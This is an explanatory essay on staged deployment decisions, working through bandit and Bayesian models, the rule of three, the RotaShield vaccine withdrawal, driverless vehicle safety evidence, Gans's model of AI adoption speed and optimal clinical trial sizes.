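# Staged deployment when the first users and bystanders reveal the risk: how individuals, groups and regulators decide

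## The decision, and the basic model of learning by trying

Staged deployment means releasing a product, policy or technology to a limited number of people or places first, then deciding whether to extend it, keep it at that scale or withdraw it. Drug makers, software firms and city governments all work this way because laboratory tests and forecasts miss some risks that appear only in ordinary use. The first people exposed supply the evidence for everyone else, and many of them never agreed to do so. Statisticians and economists have studied how long it makes sense to keep trying something uncertain, and how groups vote on the question. Ethicists have asked what a community owes to the people it learns from.

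In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, whether or not anybody calls it one. Google Glass counted as an experiment, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. He starts from David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time its effects are plain, it is hard to change because society has built itself around it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

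### Five councillors and a bus route

In this example, a five-member council decides at the start of each period whether driverless or ordinary buses will serve one district until the next meeting. The ordinary buses are the safe option, meaning only that everyone knows what they deliver. The driverless buses are the risky option because they may turn out to be far better or useless. The exposed people include passengers, who choose to board, and pedestrians, who could be hit by a bus without having made any such choice. A pedestrian who lives in the next town and has no vote or other say in the decision is an outsider.

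Cobb County, near Atlanta, is doing something close to this. Its five-member board has a chair elected by the whole county and four district commissioners. In late July 2026 the board approved a three-year trial of driverless shuttles around a baseball stadium, according to WSB-TV's *Driverless shuttle program to hit road in metro Atlanta county*. The board had reached that vote in steps. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reported that an earlier shuttle carried 4,450 riders between July 2023 and March 2024, and that the board then voted separately for a second phase. After the 2026 vote the county still had to settle the routes and the technology, and officials told the radio station 97.1 The River that they hoped to start service by the end of 2027.

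Four things can vary separately in a decision like this: what the trial shows, whom it can hurt, who decides, and what anyone can undo afterwards. A trial on a closed track with paid volunteers can hurt only people who have agreed to the risk, and the operator can shut it down in a minute, but it shows little about children running out between parked cars. A trial on a busy shopping street shows a great deal, but it can hurt passers-by who never agreed to the risk. The council can bring back the ordinary buses next period, but it cannot undo a pedestrian's death.

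Van de Poel's framework has sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment, and they cover all four. He asks for monitoring and for scaling up slowly enough to learn; for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; for approval by democratically legitimate bodies; and for harm that people can reverse or, failing that, compensate. He does not simply require everyone's informed consent, as a medical trial would. Organisers often cannot identify everybody a technology might affect, and if they could, each person would hold a veto. People also don't yet have the facts they would need to be well informed. Approval by an elected body avoids the veto, but a majority could sacrifice a few people for the general good, so he adds that subjects should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. For a pedestrian in the bus district, withdrawing would mean staying off the street.

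Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) lists them among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. The council's choice creates a harmful externality, the risk to pedestrians, and a helpful one, the evidence that neighbouring towns get for free.

### Belief, evidence and time

A belief here is the probability the decision maker assigns to the driverless service being good. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising that probability when new evidence arrives, based on how likely that evidence would be if the service were good and how likely it would be if it were not.

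Suppose the council starts with a belief of 0.5 that the service is good. A good service would produce an unmistakable success in its first month about 57% of the time, and a bad one never would. If a hundred councils started in this position, fifty would have a bad service and see no success in the first month. The other fifty would have a good service, and about 22 of them would also see no success. So about 22 of the 72 councils without a success would have a good service, and a council that sees none should lower its belief from 0.5 to about 0.3.

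Discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. As of February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the rate for short-term British public projects at 3.5% a year after inflation, so £100 of benefit next year counts as a little under £97 today. The rate matters for trials because their costs come now and most of their gains come later.

### The two-armed bandit

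In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" (an old name for a slot machine), a gambler chooses among several arms with unknown payouts and must use the same pulls both to earn money and to learn which arm pays best. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe a tension between exploration, trying each arm to find the best, and exploitation, playing the arm that currently looks best.

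The problem began in medicine. In *Likelihood that One Unknown Probability exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) wanted to use limited early data to steer patients towards the better of two treatments, and calculated the expected "sacrifice" of patients to the worse one. The name "two-armed bandit" dates from 1956, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019). Clinical trials are still the textbook example, but *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) found that trial designers had used almost none of the theory.

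The version that suits the buses comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004). Strulovici later built a theory of majority voting on it in *Learning While Voting* (2009), with a lone decision maker as the benchmark. For now, we assume the five councillors agree about everything and act as one decision maker.

The safe option yields s per year. The risky option is good with probability p and bad otherwise. If it is good, successes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Each is worth h, so the option yields g = λh a year on average. If it is bad, it never yields anything. We assume that s lies between zero and g, so the better choice depends on whether the risky option is good or bad. For the buses, a success might be a match night when the driverless fleet clears a crowd that the ordinary buses would have left at the stop.

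Since a bad service never produces a success, a single one settles the matter and the belief jumps to 1. Until then, every quiet day counts against the driverless buses, and the belief slides down at the rate

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

On days without news, the council's belief falls fastest when it is most unsure and slowly when it is nearly certain either way. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, call this a good-news model. When the informative event is an accident, days without one raise the belief instead.

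### Where to stop

A council that ignored learning would compare this year's expected payoffs. The driverless buses bring pg on average and the ordinary ones bring s, so the council would stop as soon as p fell below s/g, which economists call the myopic cut-off.

A council that takes learning into account should run the driverless buses for longer, up to the cut-off at which it is indifferent between stopping now and continuing for one more moment. If it stops, it earns s for ever, because running the ordinary buses produces no new evidence that could change its belief. Discounted at rate r, that income is worth s/r today.

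If the council goes on for another moment, it earns pg on average. It also has a chance of a success, which arrives at rate λp as far as the council can tell. A success would lift the value of the future from s/r to g/r. A blank moment costs it nothing beyond the payoff forgone, since it can stop straight afterwards and still have s/r. Indifference therefore requires

pg + λp(g − s)/r = s.

Write μ for r/λ, which measures the council's impatience against the speed of the evidence. Multiply through by μ, collect the terms in p, and the cut-off is

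p = μs / (μg + g − s).

If r = 1, λ = 10, s = 1 and g = 10, then μ is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.1 divided by 10, or 0.01, compared with a myopic cut-off of 0.1. So the council that counts the value of learning keeps the driverless buses running until it thinks the chance that they are any good is only 1 in 100, while the myopic council stops at 1 in 10. The indifference condition holds at 0.01. Running the driverless buses brings in an expected 0.1 a year where the ordinary ones would bring in 1, a loss of 0.9. Successes arrive at an expected rate of 0.1 a year and each would add 9 to the value of the future, an expected gain of 0.9 a year.

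Two of these assumptions strongly favor the risky option. A good driverless service is worth ten times the old one, and its quality becomes clear within weeks. But r = 1 works against the risky option because it represents extreme impatience, with a benefit one year away counting for only 37% of its value. Changing one number at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Case | Cut-off with learning | Myopic cut-off |
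|---|---|---|
| r = 1, λ = 10, s = 1, g = 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Discount rate near the Treasury's, r = 0.035 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| Rarer, bigger successes: λ = 1, g still 10 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Good service worth only twice the old one, g = 2 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

The myopic cut-off does not depend on patience or the speed of evidence, but the other cut-off changes by a factor of more than a hundred between the second and third rows. A high r can reflect either impatience or an expectation that the council will soon lose its grant, and the driverless buses with it. Expecting that loss has the same effect on the formula as impatience, because the council would have less time to use what it learns.

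### Option value, and what it costs

The gap between 0.01 and 0.1 comes from option value, the extra value of being able to change course after learning something. Suppose the belief is 0.05 in the worked case. Running the ordinary buses for ever is worth 1 a year, and committing to the driverless buses for ever is worth only 0.5. Trying the driverless buses for about two months, and going back if no success has come, is worth the equivalent of 1.23 a year, more than either commitment. The trial will end without a success 96 times in 100, but the gains in the other four outweigh the losses from those failures.

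Keller and colleagues point out that a decision maker who follows the best policy will sometimes abandon a risky option that was good all along. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the patient council waits about five and a half months for a first success before it gives up. A good service has a one in 99 chance of producing no success in that time. The myopic council gives up after about eleven weeks and abandons a good service one time in nine. The opposite mistake, keeping a bad service permanently, cannot happen in this model, but only because a bad service never produces a success, and real evidence is seldom that clear.

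The model so far leaves out harm to pedestrians. A bad driverless service yields nothing, and the only loss from trying it is the ordinary service that the district goes without. Suppose driverless buses also cause frights and minor injuries to people in the street, equivalent to a loss of 1 a year, whether or not the service is good. If the council counts that harm, the same reasoning puts the cut-off at about 0.022. If it leaves the harm out, the cut-off stays at 0.01, and between 0.022 and 0.01 pedestrians are exposed to harm from a trial that is no longer worth running. The formula is reliable only if s and g include the gains and losses of everyone affected. It also assumes that returning to the ordinary buses restores s in full, which may be true of the timetable but is not true if the trial has killed someone.

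Stopping may not freeze the belief either, because a city can watch other cities. In November 2026 a Washington, D.C. council committee voted down a bill that would have let driverless taxis operate there by 2028, with a cap of 800 vehicles. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, one of the members who opposed it, said that the city "cannot be a guinea pig", according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Waymo already runs robotaxis in fifteen other cities, so Washington can learn something from them without going first.

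Keller and colleagues studied several players who face the same unknown and see each other's results. Each is tempted to let the others do the trying. In the symmetric equilibrium, they all stop at the lone player's cut-off, 0.01 in the worked case, regardless of how many players there are. Fifteen cities acting in their joint interest would keep trying down to a cut-off of about 0.0007, because a success anywhere would benefit all fifteen.

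That result assumes that what is good in one city is good in every city. The Washington members who voted no disputed this, citing motorcades, protests and the pedestrians on the capital's streets. To the extent that they are right, Washington cannot learn from Houston's experience and is in the same position as the lone council, where beliefs change only if somebody tries. Waymo has been testing its cars in Washington with human drivers on board for more than two years, and for now that is the only local trial from which the city can learn.

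## How exposure turns into evidence of harm

If Waymo's cars go another year in Washington without hitting anyone, the city's council should worry about them a little less. How much less depends on how likely dangerous cars would have been to hit someone in that time. With trained drivers ready to take the wheel, even dangerous cars might well have hit nobody.

### Confidence from silence

The five councillors in the bus example were learning from good news, and their typical mistake was to give up on good buses too soon. In bad-news learning, the informative event is a harm, so a council becomes more confident in the buses with each day that passes without one. It may come to trust dangerous buses that have caused no harm so far only by luck.

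Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives a simple model for a regulator deciding how quickly to let AI spread. Here μ, which earlier measured impatience, is the probability that the product is harmful, and x is the probability that a harmful product shows its harm during one stage of deployment. A harmless product never shows any harm.

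Take a hundred councils with μ = 0.2 and x = 0.5. Twenty of them have dangerous buses, and ten of those twenty see an accident. The other ten see nothing, and neither do the eighty councils with safe buses. So 90 councils have a quiet first stage, ten of them with dangerous buses, and each of the 90 should lower its probability of harm from 20% to about 11%. For any μ and x, the belief after silence is

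μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ).

The formula is easier to use with odds, because a quiet stage simply multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − x. The councils' odds started at 1 to 4 and fell to 1 to 8 after the first quiet stage. A second would lower them to 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. If x had been 0.05, the first stage would have lowered the probability only from 20% to 19%.

So the value of silence depends on x. Gans sets x equal to the rate of adoption, so that full adoption is certain to expose any harm. In a real trial, x depends on how many people the trial exposes, how common the harm is and whether anybody notices it. If everyone exposed to a harmful product runs the same independent risk of 1 in 10,000, and somebody notices every injury, the numbers come out like this:

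| People exposed, with no injury | Chance that a harmful product would have injured someone (x) | Probability of harm, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1% |

A council learns next to nothing about a harm this rare from a pilot with a thousand people, however smoothly it goes.

### The rule of three

Often people have no particular rate of harm in mind, only a record with no accidents in it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, of a formula credited to Hanley. When none of n patients has had the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, if n is more than 30.

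The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate is p, the chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A surgeon with 300 uneventful operations can rule out complication rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, seeing no cases among 10,000 people rules out only rates above 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people with no cases.

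The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of harm, and people who treat that limit as a best guess in order to be cautious can go wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. Suppose a council has seen no injuries in 10,000 rides and therefore budgets for three in every 10,000. It could reject buses that are very probably safer than the ones they would replace. The rule is useful for checking what a trial could have missed, but to decide what to do next, the council needs a belief about how likely harm was before the trial began.

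The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. At the time of the paper, Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before release, and they called for regulations designed to change as the evidence came in.

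By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million needed if a fleet has killed nobody. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo logged its miles by running a taxi service, so passengers and pedestrians supplied much of the evidence that test drivers could not.

More common harms show up much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need fewer than 4 million injury-free miles to pass the same test. Waymo can already compare injuries to people outside the car, and it reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers.

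### RotaShield

In Gans's model, one harmful event is enough to establish the risk. In medicine it seldom is, because most of the harms that a vaccine or drug might cause also happen to people who never took it. This problem arose with RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40 of them. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 children a year.

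The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes 27 early trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines in *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into the next, compared with one of the 4,633 infants who received a placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. If it causes one extra case per 10,000 infants, there was an even chance that it would cause no cases in a group that size.

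Regulators licensed RotaShield on August 31, 1998, but they kept watching for intussusception because of the five cases. The package insert listed it as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring. As a condition of the licence, the manufacturer, Wyeth, paid for a follow-up study at Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in northern California.

The warning came from a cruder source, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports from doctors, parents and manufacturers of anything that goes wrong after a vaccination. In the previous eight years it had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines. Between mid-December 1998 and early June 1999 it received ten after RotaShield, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a CDC account from 2004. By early July the RotaShield total had reached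 15. Eight of the infants needed surgery to free the bowel, and all 15 recovered.

The number of reports alone could not show that the vaccine was causing harm. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that July, the CDC estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses and that 14 to 16 of them would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance. The system had received only 11 such reports for the same period. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and the pattern of reported cases was suspicious, since 13 of the 15 followed a first dose and 12 began within a week of vaccination.

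Two other sources also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years (one infant followed for one year is one infant-year), compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. Minnesota's rate in the week after a dose was 292. Both figures were based on a handful of infants, too few to settle the question. On July 16 the CDC nevertheless advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm, and the agency expected more data within months.

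Later data clearly linked the vaccine to intussusception. Investigators in 19 states compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not, and found it 37 times as likely three to seven days after a first dose as without the vaccine. A separate study of health-plan members put the figure at 30. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, and on October 22 the advisers dropped their recommendation, as the CDC reported in *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. The CDC added that countries where rotavirus did more damage might reasonably decide otherwise. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarise a workshop that estimated about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with estimates ranging from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

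Merck was developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to look for a harm of this size before licensing. Companies usually test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of them on a placebo. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and lost track of fewer than one infant in a thousand. Whenever doctors confirmed a case of intussusception, an independent board found out whether that infant had received the vaccine. It then compared the running totals with preset limits and could recommend stopping the trial if they were exceeded.

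The planners simulated the trial thousands of times. A vaccine as harmful as RotaShield crossed a limit in 85% to 91% of runs, and a harmless one did so in 6%. The plan called for 60,000 infants, with further groups of 10,000 if the results were still too uncertain. Merck needed one extra group.

Merck gave RotaTeq to about 35,000 infants in its trial, and GlaxoSmithKline tested its own vaccine, Rotarix, on more than 60,000. Neither trial found a significant risk of intussusception, but Glass and Parashar (2014) report in *Rotavirus Vaccines* that later studies did, after more than seven years of use. These studies found between one and five extra cases per 100,000 infants. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, the chance that RotaTeq would cause even one case among the infants who received it in Merck's trial was about 50%, the same as for RotaShield's 7,000. This time the authorities kept the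 vaccines in use. By one estimate for the United States, they prevented about 53,000 hospital stays among each year's newborns and caused between 45 and 213 cases of intussusception.

### When silence misleads

People running a trial can easily overestimate x and so read too much into a stage with no reported harm. One reason is that harm can be delayed. Doctors caught RotaShield's harm because infants developed a distinctive illness within days. If a product causes harm only after three years, x is zero for a one-year trial, even with a million participants. The CDC's 2004 account lists slow-onset disorders among the harder cases for vaccine monitoring, along with very rare harms such as the paralysis that the old oral polio vaccine caused about once in a million doses.

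Harm also goes unseen when nobody monitors the people affected. The American reporting system missed about half the cases of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination. If the hundred councils can detect only half the accidents they thought they could, so that x is 0.25, a stage with no reported accidents should leave their estimate at 16%, not 11%. In New Delhi, researchers found no hospital cases of intussusception in an area with 48,000 infants. Peter and Myers suggest that the condition may be rarer there or that families may not have brought sick children to a hospital.

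Driverless cars have a similar gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies are not required to publish theirs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Harm to outsiders is especially easy to miss. A passenger can complain through the bus company's app, but a pedestrian from the next town who falls while jumping clear of a bus may never report it to anyone who records such incidents.

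Some harms do not exist until many people use the product. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find only a technology's direct effects, not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. A new social media algorithm might have no noticeable effect on a few test users but change how people behave when a whole country has it. On the bus route, five vehicles that halt whenever they lose their data connection are a nuisance, but five hundred could block ambulances. The rule of three cannot bound the risk of such harms, because it assumes that each exposure carries the same risk however many others there are.

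The first users may also differ from later ones. Peter and Myers report that infants from better-off families were more likely to get RotaShield and less likely to develop intussusception regardless of vaccination. A simple comparison with unvaccinated infants would therefore have made the vaccine look safer than it was. Even after a trial with 70,000 infants, regulators asked Merck for further studies of RotaTeq because infants vaccinated in routine use may not resemble those in a trial. Later users may also face a lower risk than earlier ones. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* describes an analysis of seven African countries that found no significant increase in intussusception after Rotarix.

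Results can differ between places as well as between people. The insurers' study, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above in Austin. The Washington members therefore had some reason to doubt that other cities' results would carry over. Organisers' choice of whom or where to expose first limits what they can learn.

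### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of finding out what a technology does. Learning by doing comes from scaling it up, and learning by waiting comes from the passage of time at a given scale. Scaling up can spread a dangerous technology that nobody can then withdraw, but waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

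Gans makes a similar distinction. In his version of learning by doing, x rises with adoption. In what he calls lab learning, x is fixed regardless of adoption, so a regulator can hold a product back and still learn about it. He expects lab learning to work where the product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with drugs and building materials, and to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a bus company can test its brakes on a closed track, but it will not learn there whether teenagers will step in front of a bus they know will stop.

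Detecting harm takes both enough people and enough time, and more of one cannot always make up for too little of the other. Suppose a product injures 1 person in 10,000, two years after exposure. A company that exposes a million people and checks them for one year will find nothing. If it exposes a thousand people and follows them for ten years, it has a 10% chance of seeing at least one injury. If it follows 30,000 people for a little over two years, the chance is 95%.

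Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not assume that the two kinds of learning are independent, because later information can change the meaning of earlier signals. In 1998, for example, the five cases in the early rotavirus trials were a possible warning about RotaShield. Investigators then found that the vaccine raised the risk mainly after the first dose, somewhat after the second and not at all after the third. All five trial cases had followed a second or third dose, so some were probably coincidences, although the five cases had led officials to ask for monitoring.

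Evidence kept arriving after the July 1999 pause stopped new vaccinations, but only because so many infants had already had the vaccine. Doctors could report cases of intussusception among them, and researchers could search hospital records for others. By the end of the year, the reporting system had received 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August, up from the 15 that prompted the pause. If officials had instead waited before licensing, without vaccinating anyone else, they would still have had only the original 7,000 infants to learn from.

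## How large the first stage should be when deployment can be undone

A council that learns about risk mainly from use has to choose how much use to allow at first. The choice is simplest when the council can withdraw the buses completely and the harm then stops. We assume that both conditions hold and that the council wants the utilitarian optimum, the policy with the highest total expected welfare for passengers, pedestrians and outsiders, in the first stage and afterwards.

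### All or nothing

Gans divides time into two periods. In the first, the regulator (here the council) picks a scale x between 0 (no driverless buses) and 1 (driverless buses throughout the district). At full scale, the buses bring a benefit b per period, but with probability μ they are dangerous and also do damage d. Both benefit and damage are proportional to the scale. Since d is larger than b, nobody would knowingly run dangerous buses. As before, x is also the chance that, if the buses are dangerous, the council finds out during the first period. The council then chooses a scale for the second period, whose gains and losses are discounted by a factor δ because they come later.

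A council that could learn nothing would deploy whenever μ was below b/d. A council that can learn should accept a higher risk. If it deploys fully, the first period is worth b − μd on average, and by the end of it the council knows whether the buses are dangerous. With probability 1 − μ they are safe, so it keeps them and earns b again. Otherwise it withdraws them and earns nothing more. Full deployment is therefore worth

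b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is at least zero, the value of never deploying, as long as

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but that is a slip, since the sum in the proof leads to a plus.)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.39, against 0.25 without learning. Suppose a hundred councils with μ = 0.3, between the two limits, all deploy fully. They gain 100 in the first period, but the 30 with dangerous buses suffer damage of 4 each, or 120 in total, which leaves a net loss of 20. In the second period those 30 go back to ordinary buses and the other 70 gain 70, which discounting reduces to 63, so overall the councils are 43 ahead.

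Trying the buses in a tenth of the district first might seem more prudent, but in this model it is worse than doing nothing.

| Share of the district in the first period | Expected gain, first period | Expected gain, second period (discounted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

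After an uneventful trial in a tenth of the district, the council would still put the probability of danger at 28%, above the 25% maximum at which it would continue. It would withdraw the buses whatever the trial showed, so the trial has drawbacks but cannot change the decision. The first stage would have to cover at least 22% of the district for the council to continue after an uneventful trial.

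The best first stage is either the whole district or none of it, because above 22%, every extra 1% of the district adds the same expected loss in the first period (0.002) and the same improvement in the second (0.0081). If going from 30% to 31% is worthwhile, so is every further increase up to 100%.

The case for deploying fully at μ = 0.3 depends on learning by doing. Gans finds that if evidence would arrive at the same rate at any scale, the prospect of learning should not affect the first stage of a reversible deployment. In that case, a council at μ = 0.3 would wait a period, and one at 0.2 would deploy fully at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption, but in their model society learns as time passes and may be unable to go back. Gans thinks AI often requires learning by doing. Economic Policy's summary of his argument,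 *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. In the final version of his paper (2025), Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

Learning about the danger is less valuable when accidents do less damage. If the council fits gentler bumpers and cuts d from 4 to 2, each extra 1% of the district in the first stage improves the second-period outcome by 0.0027 instead of 0.0081. At μ = 0.3 the council would still deploy fully, but now because it expects a gain in the first period rather than because it needs the evidence.

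### When the first people exposed provide most of the evidence

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. The article is about consequences that are difficult to reverse. His results for these differ from his results for reversible deployment, where a small first stage is never best in his model. However, a small first stage can be best even for a fully reversible product if the first people exposed provide more evidence than later ones.

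Each additional person exposed usually reveals less than the one before. If a dangerous product injures 1 person in 10,000, as before, the first 10,000 people exposed give a 63% chance of seeing an injury, the next 20,000 add 32 percentage points, and the 70,000 after that add only 5. Suppose the full bus service exposes 100,000 people, a single injury is enough to reveal the danger, and b, d, δ and μ are unchanged. The best first stage is then about 37,000 people, which gives the council a 98% chance of detecting the danger if the buses are dangerous. Its total value is 0.54, compared with 0.43 for exposing everyone. Adding the other 63,000 people would lower the expected value of the first period by 0.13 and raise that of the second by only 0.02.

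The best first stage grows slowly with the size of the city. If the full service would expose a million people, the best first stage exposes about 60,000, or 6% of them. Even with diminishing returns, a trial can be too small to be useful, because with fewer than about 2,500 people, the absence of reported harm would still not persuade the council to continue.

A council that starts at μ = 0.2 should deploy fully even here. It expects more benefit than damage in the first period, so a smaller first stage would lose some of that benefit and provide less evidence, and it can withdraw the buses later. For a decision maker who expects a net benefit, a small first stage makes sense only if harm is hard to reverse or if people lose little by waiting for the results. Future patients often lose little by waiting, because many of them have not fallen ill yet.

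### Trial size and population size

Suppose doctors will treat 100 patients with the same disease. The standard treatment works for half of them. The doctors think the success rate of a new treatment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They can give the new treatment to a few patients first and then choose one treatment for all the rest. Each patient they add to the trial improves that choice but leaves one fewer patient to benefit from it.

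Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, conclude that with 100 patients in total, the best trial has nine. If at least five of the nine recover, the other 91 should get the new treatment.

| Patients in the trial | Expected recoveries among all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58.3 |
| 9 | 60.3 |
| 20 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 56.1 |
| 100 | 50.0 |

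If the doctors knew the new treatment's success rate from the start, they could expect 62.5 recoveries. The result from the first trial patient therefore provides about two-thirds of the improvement that knowing the rate would bring.

For large populations, the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients. Cheng, Su and Berry (2003), in *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, found this for treatments that either succeed or fail, and Stallard and colleagues extended it to many other kinds of outcome. The reasoning starts from the cost of a trial with n patients, which is proportional to n, say cn. After the trial, the observed success rate is typically wrong by something like 1/√n. So the doctors are likely to choose the wrong treatment only if the two success rates are about that close, and the chance that they are is itself roughly proportional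 to 1/√n. Such a mistake costs each later patient about 1/√n as well. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected loss per later patient of k/n, for some constant k, or about kN/n for a population of N. The total,

cn + kN/n,

is smallest when n = √(kN/c).

In the doctors' example k and c are equal, so the formula gives a trial of √N patients. For 100 patients that is 10, close to the exact answer of nine. For 10,000 patients it is 100, and for a million it is 1,000, or 0.1%. Whether a trial of a given size is far too large or far too small can therefore depend on how common the disease is.

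The result depends on three conditions. N must be known, or replaced by the expected number of patients before a better treatment arrives. Patients must not expect to do better in the trial than they would with the better treatment outside it. The doctors must also think the two treatments could be almost equally good. The council did not meet this last condition because it believed its buses were either safe or clearly harmful, so its best trial grew even more slowly than the square root.

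Stallard and colleagues also assume that doctors will adopt whichever treatment looks better, however slim the evidence. In another of their examples, the square-root formula gives a trial of 102 patients, close to the exact best size of 95. If a treatment only broke even, doctors would still adopt it 39% of the time after a trial of 102. Conventional trials typically hold that error rate to 5%. Wrongly adopting a treatment that breaks even does almost no net harm, so the higher error rate is less worrying than it looks. But a regulator who insists on strong evidence will need a larger trial than the formula suggests.

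Their most realistic example is a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, for Navajo infants. About 5,400 Navajo children are born each year, so 20 years of births gives a population of 108,000. Before the trial, the planners expect 5 cases per 1,000 vaccinated children and about 7.5 per 1,000 without the vaccine, but they are unsure of both figures. The best trial gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585, together about 4% of the population. With this trial, they can expect 417 cases over the 20 years, compared with 540 if they vaccinated everyone without a trial. The square-root formula gives a trial almost a fifth larger but adds only half a case to the expected total, so planners do not need to get the size exactly right.

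It is worth starting smaller when there will be another chance to learn later. Cheng and colleagues found that when one treatment is already well understood, the best first stage grows with the cube root of N, the number of patients, if there are three stages, rather than the square root, as with two. For a million patients, the cube root is 100 and the square root is 1,000, although the actual sizes also depend on constants like k and c.

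### Raising exposure in steps

Software firms can use many stages because engineers can switch a new feature off again for everyone. They normally increase the number of users at each step. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) includes this convention in a marking scheme for rollout plans, which gives 25 points out of 100 for making each phase larger than the last and 35 for starting with low-risk groups. Small stages limit the disruption if the software fails, but they reveal defects more slowly. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) focuses on this trade-off.

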